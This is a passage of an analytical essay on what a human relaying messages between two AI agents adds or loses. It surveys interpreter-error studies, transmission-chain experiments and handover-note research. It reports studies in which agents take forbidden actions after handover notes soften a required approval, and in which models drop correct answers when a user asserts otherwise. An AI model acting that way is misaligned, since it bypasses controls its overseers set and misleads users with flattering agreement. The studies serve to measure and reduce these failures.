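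Dimmick (1974), in *The Gate Keeper*, describes how research had moved on from the prejudices of individual gatekeepers and increasingly looked at the organisations around them. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The roots of a sociology of news*, discuss White's study alongside a 1955 study by the sociologist Warren Breed, who examined how newsrooms teach reporters to follow policy without much need for orders.

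For a relay, this suggests checking the earlier steps before blaming the person. A selects which twelve facts to report from everything it saw in the shop's records. The chat program determines how much of A's work the developer can easily copy. The developer's preferences affect only what is left, and may play no part if the developer habitually pastes the last message on the screen.

### Interpreters between doctor and patient

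A medical interpreter is much closer than a newspaper editor to a human relaying messages between two AI agents. The interpreter carries messages in both directions between two people who can't check them, while the editor serves readers who don't reply.

In 2003 the paediatrician Glenn Flores and his co-authors analysed recordings of 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a hospital's children's clinic and found an average of 31 interpreting errors per visit. Omissions made up 52% of the errors. The rest were substitutions, additions, editorial remarks and "false fluency", which means using a made-up or incorrect word, such as "ear-o" for the Spanish *oreja*. The researchers judged that 63% of all errors could have had clinical consequences. Flores (2005), in *The Impact of Medical Interpreter Services on the Quality of Health Care*, gives examples in which interpreters told families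 the wrong dose of a drug or the wrong number of days to take it, or left out drug allergies.

The study was small, and Flores notes that even its professional interpreters had little or no training. In a larger follow-up in 2012, he and his colleagues recorded 57 visits to two emergency departments. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reports 1,884 errors, or 33 per visit, almost the same rate as in the first study. But this time the researchers judged that only 18% of the errors had potential clinical consequences. The two settings differed, and "potential" consequences depend on what a rater can imagine going wrong, so neither percentage is a rate of actual harm.

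*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a 2023 review, breaks down the errors in the 2012 study by type of interpreter. It reports that 12% of professional interpreters' errors had possible clinical consequences, compared with 22% for untrained stand-ins, such as relatives, and 20% where there was no interpreter. For professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%. Omissions were common in every group, at 42% of errors for professionals, 46% for stand-ins and 54% without an interpreter. Training apparently did more to keep errors harmless than to prevent omissions.

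There is less evidence of actual harm. Flores's 2005 review includes a study by Elderkin-Thompson and co-authors of 21 visits in which nurses interpreted. Interpreting errors were frequent, but a check of the medical records found no inappropriate care. Visits went better when the interpreter edited little, and when the doctor restated what the patient had said and the interpreter translated the restatement back for the patient. They went worse when the interpreter resolved a contradiction by giving the doctor the clinical information the doctor seemed to expect.

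The linguist Brad Davidson (2000), in *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, studied interpreters in a hospital's internal medicine clinic and concluded that they took an active part in the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose partly by deciding which of a patient's remarks are relevant, and the interpreters made some of those decisions before the doctor could. Davidson found that their main priority was to keep the interview on track and the doctor on schedule. They often interpreted selectively, and they often answered patients' questions themselves without the doctor necessarily knowing that the patient had asked anything.

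Interpreters' gatekeeping was harder to notice because the hospital officially regarded them as neutral converters of words, so nobody had a reason to monitor their judgement. Davidson thought that interpreters could never simply repeat what was said, but that they could interpret evenly for both sides without acting as an additional gatekeeper. People are similarly less likely to monitor the judgement of a developer who relays messages between AI agents and says "I just copy things across".

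In *Loss of patient centeredness in interpreter-mediated primary care visits*, Roter, Gregorich and colleagues (2020) coded every statement in 55 recorded visits with professional Cantonese, Mandarin or Spanish interpreters. On average, interpreters conveyed 97 of the 218 statements clinicians made per visit and 76 of the 131 patients made.

A raw count overstates the loss, since an interpreter can combine two short statements into one sentence without dropping anything. But this does not easily explain the differences between categories. Interpreters conveyed 78% of clinicians' medical information but only 53% of their emotional statements, such as reassurance. They conveyed 32% of what the researchers called partnership facilitation, which includes checking that the patient has understood and asking for an opinion. The interpreters seem to have prioritised what they took to be the purpose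 of the visit. In one category they added material, asking about a quarter more medical questions on patients' behalf than the patients had asked.

Roter and colleagues also asked patients how well the interpreter had listened. Ratings were higher when personal and emotional talk made up a larger share of what the interpreter conveyed, but they had no significant link to the share of such talk in what the patient and clinician had said. The researchers suggest that patients can't judge a conversation they only partly understand.

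A 2024 review, *Is Primary Care Patient Experience Associated with Provider-Patient Language Concordance*, gives similar evidence. Of six studies of interpreters and Spanish-speaking patients' experience, two found it better with interpreters, two found no link and two found it worse. Only the last two had examined the content of the conversations. B is in the patient's position, so its satisfaction with the developer's message would be weak evidence that the message was complete.

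### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how offices lose information through what they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence, then passes on the inference instead of the evidence.

Suppose a sales department interviews fifty customers, concludes that demand next quarter will probably be between 6,000 and 14,000 units, and sends the factory only the figure 10,000. The factory orders parts for 10,000. Nobody there knows how wide the range was, or that one large customer accounted for most of that range. The factory's managers can distrust the figure, but they lack the information to correct it and can judge it only by how far they trust the sales department.

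March and Simon did not regard this as misconduct. A large organisation couldn't work if every office reread every other office's files, and the sales department presumably understands customers better than the factory does. But they saw that the practice gives power to whoever turns the evidence into a conclusion, because everyone further along must reason from that conclusion. This power is greatest where the receivers can't observe the facts themselves.

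The developer's statement "Discount codes break the checkout", which replaced A's finding about 40 failed orders, is a clear example. With A's version, B could have asked how many successful orders also carried a code, or how A had picked the 40. With the developer's version, B could only question the developer's word. Leaving out fact 12, that A had not seen the payment company's logs, had a similar effect, because without it B could not tell where the evidence stopped.

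A had already done the same thing before the developer did, when it reduced the shop's records to twelve facts. B would have had to take most of those facts on trust even if all twelve had arrived. Removing the human relay removes one round of uncertainty absorption but leaves the one in A's report.

### What carries over to AI relays

The largest difference is how much time and space it takes to pass everything on. Almost half of Mr. Gates's written reasons concerned space on the page. An interpreter has limited time with the doctor, and a factory manager can't read fifty interviews. The developer can pass all twelve facts to B, and usually much more, with almost no effort. Pasting the whole report is even quicker than trimming it. When the developer leaves something out of an ordinary report, the reason is therefore judgement, habit or haste.

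Keeping the original is also much easier when the message is an AI agent's report. White needed an editor willing to spend up to two hours a night on a box of discarded copy. Flores and Roter needed recordings, consent and trained coders. A's report is already text, so a program can save it and mark every line the developer cut or changed. The program would also have to save A's unused first report, and someone other than the developer would have to hold the saved versions.

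Access to the original message can reduce how many of a human relay's errors an AI receiver repeats. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical visit and write the clinical note, on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician, probably because they could use the clinician's own words directly but relied on the interpreter for the patient's. Omissions got through most often, in 6 and 7 cases out of 9. The sample of errors is small, and the experiment covers only the second half of a relay, from a person to an AI.

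Speakers can also use an original to catch errors. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (2025), an AI application interpreted the conversation and displayed a live transcript in the speaker's language. It rarely omitted anything, but it sometimes misheard, and once turned "little one" into "Italy won". Clinician and patient both checked the transcript as they went, so they caught every misinterpretation that came from a misheard word or misread syntax. A relay could do the equivalent by showing A what B had received, or by having B restate the problem for A to check, much as the more successful doctors did through their interpreters. A and B can both read English, so the only obstacle is that they have no connection to each other.

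Comparing texts can't show which changes matter. Roter's coders could count the missing statements, but Flores needed people with medical knowledge to identify which errors might hurt a child, and the share they judged potentially harmful still varied, from 63% in one study to 18% in the next.

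## Experiments in which people and models rewrite each other's text

Transmission chains work like the children's game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 and found that a story becomes simpler and changes meaning as people retell it. Researchers can now put a language model at any position in a chain and compare how people and models change the same text. This comparison was not possible with Mr. Gates or a hospital interpreter.

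### One person in a chain of models

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) investigated where a person has the most influence on a text that models otherwise produce. The study used six-stage chains that each produced a short story. One contributor planned the story, another drafted it, and then it went through two rounds in which one contributor reviewed it and another revised it. Some chains used only people, and others used only OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people took one of the four roles and the model took the other three. The study had 333 human writers and 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately.

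People who drafted or reviewed in the mixed chains received a model's output and passed their own to a model, so the experiment contains a complete AI-to-human-to-AI relay. But all participants, human or model, had instructions to make the story as creative as possible, whereas the developer in the checkout case was trying to convey a report.

To measure diversity, the researchers converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used these to calculate how much each story differed from those that other chains of the same type had written for the same prompt, with 0 meaning that all the stories were identical. All-AI stories were much more alike than all-human ones (0.19 against 0.53), but a separate group of readers rated the all-AI stories more creative (5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale).

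| Person's role | What the model did to the text afterwards | Final diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | Nothing | 0.40 |
| Plan | Drafted it and revised it twice | 0.36 |
| Write | Revised it twice | 0.28 |
| Review | Revised it after each review | 0.21 |
| None (all AI) | Wrote and revised everything | 0.19 |

The paper once labels the 0.40 "Human Review", but this must be a mistake for "Human Revise", because the same sentence gives Human Review the lowest score.

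When people could only comment, the stories' diversity score was 0.21, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.19 for all-AI stories. Diversity was clearly higher when people planned, drafted or revised the stories. The reviewers who could only comment could not block or rewrite anything, and a model decided what to do with their advice.

Revisers also made the final changes to the text, which may account for some of their influence. Drafts written by people were about 0.18 more diverse than all-AI drafts but lost 0.08 over two rounds of AI revision, so the amount of later AI revision clearly matters. It can't explain the reviewers' result, though, because only one AI revision followed their second set of comments, and their stories still ended up less diverse than those drafted by people, which went through two. Being able to change the text seems to matter as well as acting last.

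The planners wrote none of the story, but their stories ended up more varied than those of people who wrote the draft. Li and colleagues observe that the models kept most elements of a human plan while changing the wording. A developer who tells B what to investigate may therefore influence the repair more than one who rewords A's sentences.

Participants' sense of their own contribution did not reflect their influence. Reviewers and revisers did not differ significantly in how much they said they had contributed creatively. In the drone-oversight experiment, by contrast, people without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the outcome. Like the reviewers, a relay who adds careful comments to A's report could feel in control even if B ignores the comments.

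Diversity is a narrow measure of the reviewers' influence. If every reviewer asked for a livelier ending and the model supplied one, the stories might all improve without becoming more diverse. Stories with human reviewers had the highest average creativity rating (5.33), so the model may have followed some of their advice, but they did not differ significantly from all-AI stories. GPT-4 Turbo also dates from 2023, and a current model might follow comments more closely. The researchers tried making the model's output more random and giving each AI contributor a different persona. Both changes increased diversity, but neither raised it to the all-human level.

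### Who cuts and who keeps

Li and colleagues also had another model, Grok 4.6, label what each contributor to the all-human and all-AI chains did to the story's characters, events and other elements. Adding new elements made up 51% of people's operations and 37% of models'. People dropped elements in 14% of operations and changed an element's identity or role in another 8%. Models mostly paraphrased (44%) or added detail to existing elements (10%).

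In one all-human chain, the draft's ending implied that the heroine falls off a cliff, and a reviser changed it so that another character catches her. In an all-AI chain, a model changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes". If people and models edited technical reports the way they edited these stories, people would lose more facts than models, which would mostly reword them.

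A program checked that Grok's labels followed the coding scheme's rules, but labels that follow the rules can still be wrong. The percentages also leave out the chains that mixed people and models, so they don't show how people edit a model's text. The 14% is a share of edits, so it doesn't mean that 14% of a story was lost.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found nearly the reverse. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) started with a story about John, who can't find his key until he hears his cat playing with it behind the front door. In each of 25 rounds, participants in a grid of 25 positions chose a story from a neighbouring position and rewrote it. 879 people took part, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled every position in one network and half the positions in another.

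In the human-only network, "John", "cat" and "keys" from the original story were still prominent words at the end. In the AI-only network, words such as "dreams" and "celestial" had replaced them, and many stories had moved into outer space. The instruction to "creatively elaborate on the story" apparently led GPT-4o to start afresh. Participants could also choose which story to continue, which may have helped the familiar elements last.

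The results for diversity conflict too. The AI-only network was more diverse on average than the human-only one, by a measure based on shared words, although its diversity fell over time. The mixed network started with low diversity and finished with the highest. Neither experiment supports a general rule that people cut material while models keep it, or that a person always adds diversity.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which compared people who write something for a model to finish with people who finish what a model has written. Working with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, each group produced 50 answers to each of eight tasks, such as explaining why stars are vanishing from the night sky. Both groups' answers were less varied than those of people working alone but more varied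 than those of the model alone. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a person can influence a text without being the last to work on it.

Raters preferred answers that a person drafted and the model finished to answers that the model drafted and a person finished, but the second kind took people less time. The researchers used the model's own answers to represent users who copy an AI answer unchanged. These answers reduced diversity most, but they also brought the largest gain in rated quality and took the least effort, so copying was the best choice for someone who cares only about the quality of their own text.

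### Chains of summaries

Accuracy matters more than variety in a relay between agents. Acharjee and colleagues tried to measure how much meaning a text loses as it passes along a chain of summaries. They built 700 chains from more than 200 paragraphs of news, medical abstracts, legal summaries and other texts. Each participant, human or model, summarised the previous text in 50 to 60 words without seeing the original. The table gives two of the paper's six measures.

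| Chain | Summaries in a row | Entailment | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| One AI system only (range for five systems) | 5 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Person, then model | 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Model, then person | 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

A chain of five people scored worse on entailment and BERTScore than five successive summaries by any of the AI systems. Entailment is a language model's estimate of how likely it is that the source implies the summary, and BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The paper concludes that AI-only chains drift most, but its results contradict this. The average drift per hop was 0.243 for people and between 0.113 and 0.206 for the AI systems.

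The paper also claims that mixing people and models works better than using either alone, but the experiment can't establish this because the mixed chains had two summaries and the others had five. The mixed chains therefore had three fewer chances to lose information. Even with that advantage, the better of the two mixed chains scored 0.819 for entailment, while an AI-only chain using a system called Compound Beta scored 0.822.

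The two mixed chains can at least be compared with each other, and they differ by less than 0.02 on every measure. Putting the person first gives a better BERTScore and putting the model first gives better entailment, but the differences are too small to recommend either order. The paper nevertheless describes a marked asymmetry, in which models repair human summaries while people drift away from a model's. Each mixed chain also stops after one person and one model, so neither is a full relay.

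A relay can omit facts without lowering the entailment score, because a source with twelve facts still entails a summary that contains only seven of them. The paper's hallucination index, which is meant to measure invented content, is almost exactly 1 minus the entailment score in every column of the results, so it provides no separate evidence.

A third measure, "meaning preservation entropy", can improve when a fact is lost. It is supposed to rise as facts become less certain, so lower scores are better. A fact with probability p of still being present adds −p log p to the score. That amount peaks when p is about 0.37 and falls towards zero on either side. With natural logarithms, a fact that is 95% likely to be present adds 0.049, and one that is 1% likely adds 0.046, which counts as slightly better. Compound Beta had the lowest entropy, which the paper interprets as good preservation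 of meaning. It also shared the fewest words with the source, so it may have lost more facts.

### What models lose on their own

The data-processing inequality allows a chain of relays to lose no information, so the actual loss has to be measured by experiment. Judging human relays also requires comparing them with models that pass messages to each other, because those chains lose information too.

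In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each of which saw only the previous version. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, the final text had about 50 words and kept about nine of the details. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 calls. Asking the model to write up the final version for a human reader did not restore the missing details.

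The city's name was always kept, and sums of money and quantities usually were. Percentages, quotations, officials' claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared. Half of the hedges and claims were lost after a single hop, so even a short relay can lose them. Fact 12 in the checkout report, A's statement that it had not seen the payment company's logs, is the kind of qualification that a chain tends to lose early.

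The researchers suggest that removing hedges makes tentative claims look firm, but in their own test of tone, tentative texts became firmer and certain ones became milder. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain, and scored each version's assertiveness from 0 to 10. After 100 hops, all ten scored near 4.4, so a reader could hardly tell from the final text how confident the original author had been.

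How much of an argument survived also depended on the other arguments in the text. When a text contained four arguments about housing policy or a controversial campus speaker, the persuasive ones kept about 25% of their main ideas and the weaker ones 14%. The gap was much smaller or absent when each argument went through a chain by itself. Similarly, an unlikely explanation for a fault may last longer in its own report than in one that also contains a more convincing explanation.

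People who read the final texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts less well. Like the patients who rated their interpreters, these readers could not judge what was missing.

The researchers had told the model to "share the important parts", so a model that cut a hedge was arguably doing what they asked. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested the effect of such instructions as part of an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies. It repeated a telephone game in which the original prompt told 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original faster.

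In another version, the prompt told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The result did not differ significantly from the version with no instruction (p = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two are alike. The experiment used gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the effect's size may be different today. Still, the experiment shows that models' apparent tendency to preserve messages can come from the prompt.

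Clear instructions and a capable model can make a chain almost lossless. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), every agent had to reissue a complete work brief in an assigned format. Each brief contained twelve facts, including names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, which is as many facts as A's report on the checkout contained. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, at least 97% of the facts were still recoverable after six hops in all five formats. Ordinary prose lost nothing when the instructions also asked for every fact and for exact copies of numbers, names and codes.

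A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did worse, keeping between 61% and 82% of the facts after six hops. Format made a large difference for this model. Prose with the precision instruction kept 96% of the facts after one hop and 82% after six. JSON, a structured format with fixed labels such as "people" and "quantities", kept 80% after one hop and about 75% after six. The model lost more facts at the first hop, when it had to fill in the labels, but the labels then helped it copy the message.

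Zeng's experiment differed from Ghafouri and Ferrara's in its models, texts and number of hops, so the instructions can't explain the whole difference between their results. But the experiment in *The PIMMUR Principles* changed only the instruction, and its results also suggest that the instruction matters. A developer who asks A for "a quick summary for another AI" encourages it to leave things out. Asking for every fact, with names and numbers word for word, takes almost no extra effort.

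A chain that copies messages accurately also copies their mistakes. After the third hop, Zeng replaced one person's name with another in the small model's messages. Three hops later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often in unaltered chains. The agents could not catch the error because nothing else in the message contradicted it. B is in the same position when it reads the developer's guess about the payment company.

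### Requirements that turn into remarks

A handover note can mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviewed a proposed action and correctly identified a step that had to come first, such as getting security approval before the user could send a document. Another model then wrote a handover note, and another agent used it to decide what to do, without access to the full policy. In the paper's example, the note mentioned the missing approval but called it "a formality", and the agent that read the note asked to send the document.

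Handover notes that stated the requirement directly always preserved it. Other kinds often weakened or lost it. When the note deferred responsibility for the problem, 77% of requirements lost their force, and the acting agent chose a forbidden action 61% of the time. When the note had been compressed several times, 97% lost their force, but only 32% of runs ended in a forbidden action. A good outcome therefore doesn't prove that the note preserved the requirement.

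The researchers designed these handovers to put pressure on the requirements. They also set up the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. The percentages therefore show what can go wrong under these conditions, and everyday handovers may go much better.

The repair experiments are more useful for a human relay. Sun and colleagues took 64 handover notes and ran each twice. The unchanged notes led to a forbidden action in 85% of runs. Inserting a full statement of the requirement reduced forbidden actions to zero. The statement told the agent to stop and explained what was missing, who could supply it and what the agent could safely do in the meantime. Telling the agent to check its authorisation reduced forbidden actions almost as far, to 1.6%, but left the notes as misleading as before.

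In a related test with newly written notes, adding only the label that told the agent to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the name of the missing condition reduced them to 73%. So if the developer had relayed fact 10 as "a longer wait had some side effects", someone checking for omissions might have counted it as present, but it would have been much easier for B to ignore than "Don't lengthen the wait, because it charges some customers twice".

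### Summaries of summaries

Long projects often require several handovers, and each note may draw on the one before. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules to separate the loss this causes from the other effects of a handover. An agent that knew nothing usually failed, but one that had read a 300-character statement of the rules almost always did well, so 300 characters could hold what an agent needed.

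In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the relay. After eight attempts, the relay performed about as well as a single agent did after four, or after two and a half to three for two of the models.

In the ten games where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most from relaying, the relay averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the later attempts. When the writer of each note could read the full record of all earlier attempts, the average rose to 3.47, even though the notes did not get longer. When the next agent received the full record instead of a note, the average was 4.29, about the same as the 4.24 for a single agent that made every attempt itself.

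Moving the work to a different agent therefore did no harm, but compressing once to 300 characters did some harm. About 70% of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note, with a share of 82% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-6.1 Sol lost less across all 56 games, but letting the writer see the full record still recovered more than half of its loss.

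Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several attempts. After one attempt, an agent can't yet identify which of its observations will matter, so it leaves them out, and the next agent can't combine them with its own. The notes of the two strongest models fit this explanation. A correct fact in one note was still correct in the next almost 90% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. Telling the writer to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out did not solve the problem. A note of 1,500 characters helped, probably because it had room for raw observations.

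People may not suffer the same loss. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Michael Tessler and co-authors in which chains of people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. But Liu's games differed in that the layout and starting position changed between attempts, so a successor couldn't reuse a route, and many of the rules took more than one attempt to work out.

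These chains had no human relay, but a person who carries notes between agents can run into the same problem without changing a word. If A's report summarizes an earlier summary, pasting it in full doesn't restore the information already lost. The developer would do better to give the original session record to whichever agent writes the next report.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) studied programming handovers, in which one coding agent takes over another's unfinished task. Free-form summaries often worked well. But a compressed note could omit crucial evidence, and the new agent could trust its predecessor's interpretation too much, so the paper recommends verifying handover notes. Structured notes were most useful after the first agent had tested something or responded to a failure, because the code alone doesn't show what that agent tried and what went wrong. The 60-second trial in the checkout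 case is this kind of information, since B couldn't have learned of it by reading the shop's code.

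## Experiments on what people pass to a model and how the model weighs it

The people in those writing chains were told to rewrite a text, but someone who takes a problem to an AI system has to decide what the system needs to know, often without understanding the problem well enough to judge. Researchers have measured how well people do this and, separately, how far a model trusts what a user tells it. The experiments on people started from a medical case or an exam question, whereas a relay would start from agent A's report. In most of the experiments on models, a program played the user.

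### Ten medical cases

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical cases. Each case described symptoms as though the participant had them, along with details of diet, habits and medical history, some of them irrelevant. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted an AI model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

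| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

In almost a third of the conversations, the model never named a relevant condition. When it did, participants left it out of their final answers about half the time. Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. Participants with a model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than those without one. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

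The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model talked about. One participant seemed to hold back facts to test the model's suggestions against them.

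Wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither participant could have guessed which phrase made the difference, so a person who carefully rewords a report before relaying it may still change the model's answer.

Participants then had to choose among the conditions the models suggested, which averaged 2.21 per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so the participants' judgement added very little. The scoring makes the drop from the models' suggestions to the participants' answers look somewhat worse than it was, because an answer counted as correct if any one condition in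 it was on the doctors' list, and shorter answers had fewer chances of a match.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient and passed messages to the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than people did but much less often than the models did when given the full case. Their scores showed no relationship to which cases real people found hard, so simulated users are a poor guide to the mistakes people make.

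### Exam questions in people's own words

Medical cases are long, and a participant might reasonably summarise one. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used 396 multiple-choice exam questions, most of which would have been easy to pass on whole. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement and came from MMLU, a widely used test for AI models. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer. They had to consult either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b at least once per question, in any way they liked. The dataset contains 7,336 of these conversations. For comparison, each model also answered every question 50 times from the exact text.

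Participants using GPT-4o scored lower than the model alone on 57% of the questions and higher on 15%. With Llama, they scored lower than the model alone on 39% and higher on 44%. As a result, the 25-percentage-point gap between the two models shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. People made the questions vaguer, which lowered GPT-4o's scores more than Llama's. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them.

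Only 34% of conversations matched the benchmark's assumption that the user asks the model nearly the original question and submits its answer. The other 66% included conversations in which the user overruled the model, as well as those in which the user changed the question.

Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which the participant got the question wrong even though GPT-4o always answered it correctly by itself. GPT-4o gave the participant the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of them, the participant's first real message did not closely match the question. It was often related but ambiguous, such as a mathematics problem with a necessary figure missing. GPT-4o also classified the conversations, so some of these labels may be wrong.

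Rewording a question sometimes helped. On questions that GPT-4o nearly always got wrong alone but a participant got right, the model had supplied the right answer in 49% of the conversations. The developer in the checkout case could likewise ask B a better question than the one A's report suggests. In ChatBench, though, people using the stronger model made its answers worse more often than better, even though they could have copied the full question.

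### Newer models, trained users and better questions

Both experiments tested models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated either with members of the public and 2026 models. More recent trials mostly involve people with medical training, and in these the AI model clearly helps.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of kidney cases unaided and 57.5% with AI suggestions, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The clinicians received fixed suggestions and did not have to describe the case to the model, so most of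 the 20-point gap between GPT-5 alone and the assisted clinicians probably came from clinicians not adopting correct advice. Both the models and the users differ from those in Bean's study, so these trials can't show which difference made AI assistance useful.

How advice looks also affects whether people adopt it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they were more likely to adopt correct recommendations (77%, up from 34%) but much less likely to resist incorrect ones (35%, down from 92%). A developer who trims A's report may similarly keep the lines that cite a log file and drop the ones that don't, regardless of which are true.

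A receiving model can make up for a thin message by asking questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic short, misleadingly mild opening messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from a patient who might have a blood clot. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a short instruction told the models to ask first, none of the first replies gave such advice. With the instruction, the models also wrote a summary that the patient could read out to a clinician. They did this in 10 of 12 conversations, up from none without the instruction.

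Even when the models asked more questions, they could miss the one that mattered. In one case, a patient who was vomiting had diabetes and had skipped insulin. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and only one did after the instruction. The study had only four cases and one run per condition, and its patients were scripted or simulated. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tests newer models including Claude Sonnet 5, also uses a model as the patient. Given Bean's results with simulated patients, such tests may miss much of what real people leave out.

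In the Google study *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults talked either to an agent that followed a structured list of steps to prepare them for a doctor's appointment or to a plain chatbot built on the same model. Both clinicians and participants rated the structured agent higher, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with each other. A user's impression that a conversation went well is therefore weak evidence that it covered what mattered. The study did not test whether participants reached the right diagnosis.

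### Another model's argument, presented as the user's

Some people relay messages between AI systems to check one against another. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, one user describes making models "argue with each other". When a person pastes ChatGPT's objection into Gemini without saying where it came from, Gemini receives it as the user's own words.

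*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how models respond to another model's answer, using a program to do the pasting. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. The researchers then paired models that disagreed and gave each one the other's answer in one of two ways. Either the answer arrived as the user's next message in the conversation, or the model saw both answers together in a single prompt and had to pick the more accurate one. The researchers balanced the pairs so that the model's original answer was right about half the time.

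| How the rival answer arrived | Adopted overall | Adopted when the model had been wrong | Adopted when the model had been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for comparison | 44% | 56% | 31% |
| From the user, with full reasoning | 56% | 66% | 45% |
| From the user, with half the reasoning cut | 43% | 52% | 34% |
| From the user, answer only, in neutral wording | 24% | 32% | 16% |
| From the user, as "The answer should be C" | 85% | 93% | 76% |

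Models adopted the same argument more often when it came from the user than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison, by about 12 percentage points on average. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, adopting the argument 38% of the time from the user and 46% side by side. The additional changes did not improve accuracy. Out of 100 disagreements in which the model starts out right half the time, a side-by-side comparison corrects 28 wrong answers and makes 16 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 12. The user's message corrects 33 and makes 23 wrong, for a net gain of 10.

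The two set-ups differ in more than the apparent speaker. In the conversation, the model has already given an answer when the user challenges it, whereas in the comparison it judges two finished answers at once. The experiment therefore measures the model's response to the whole situation of being contradicted by a user. B faces that situation when a developer returns with A's criticism, but less so when the developer first pastes A's report, because B has not yet taken a position.

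In the last two rows of the table, models received an answer without any reasons. They adopted it 24% of the time when the wording was neutral and 85% of the time when they were told "The answer should be C." The neutral wording asked the model to assess the answer and take its own earlier analysis into account, while the assertion did not invite it to reconsider. Models adopted the answer more often after that short sentence than after a full page of reasoning, and they abandoned three quarters of their correct answers in response to it.

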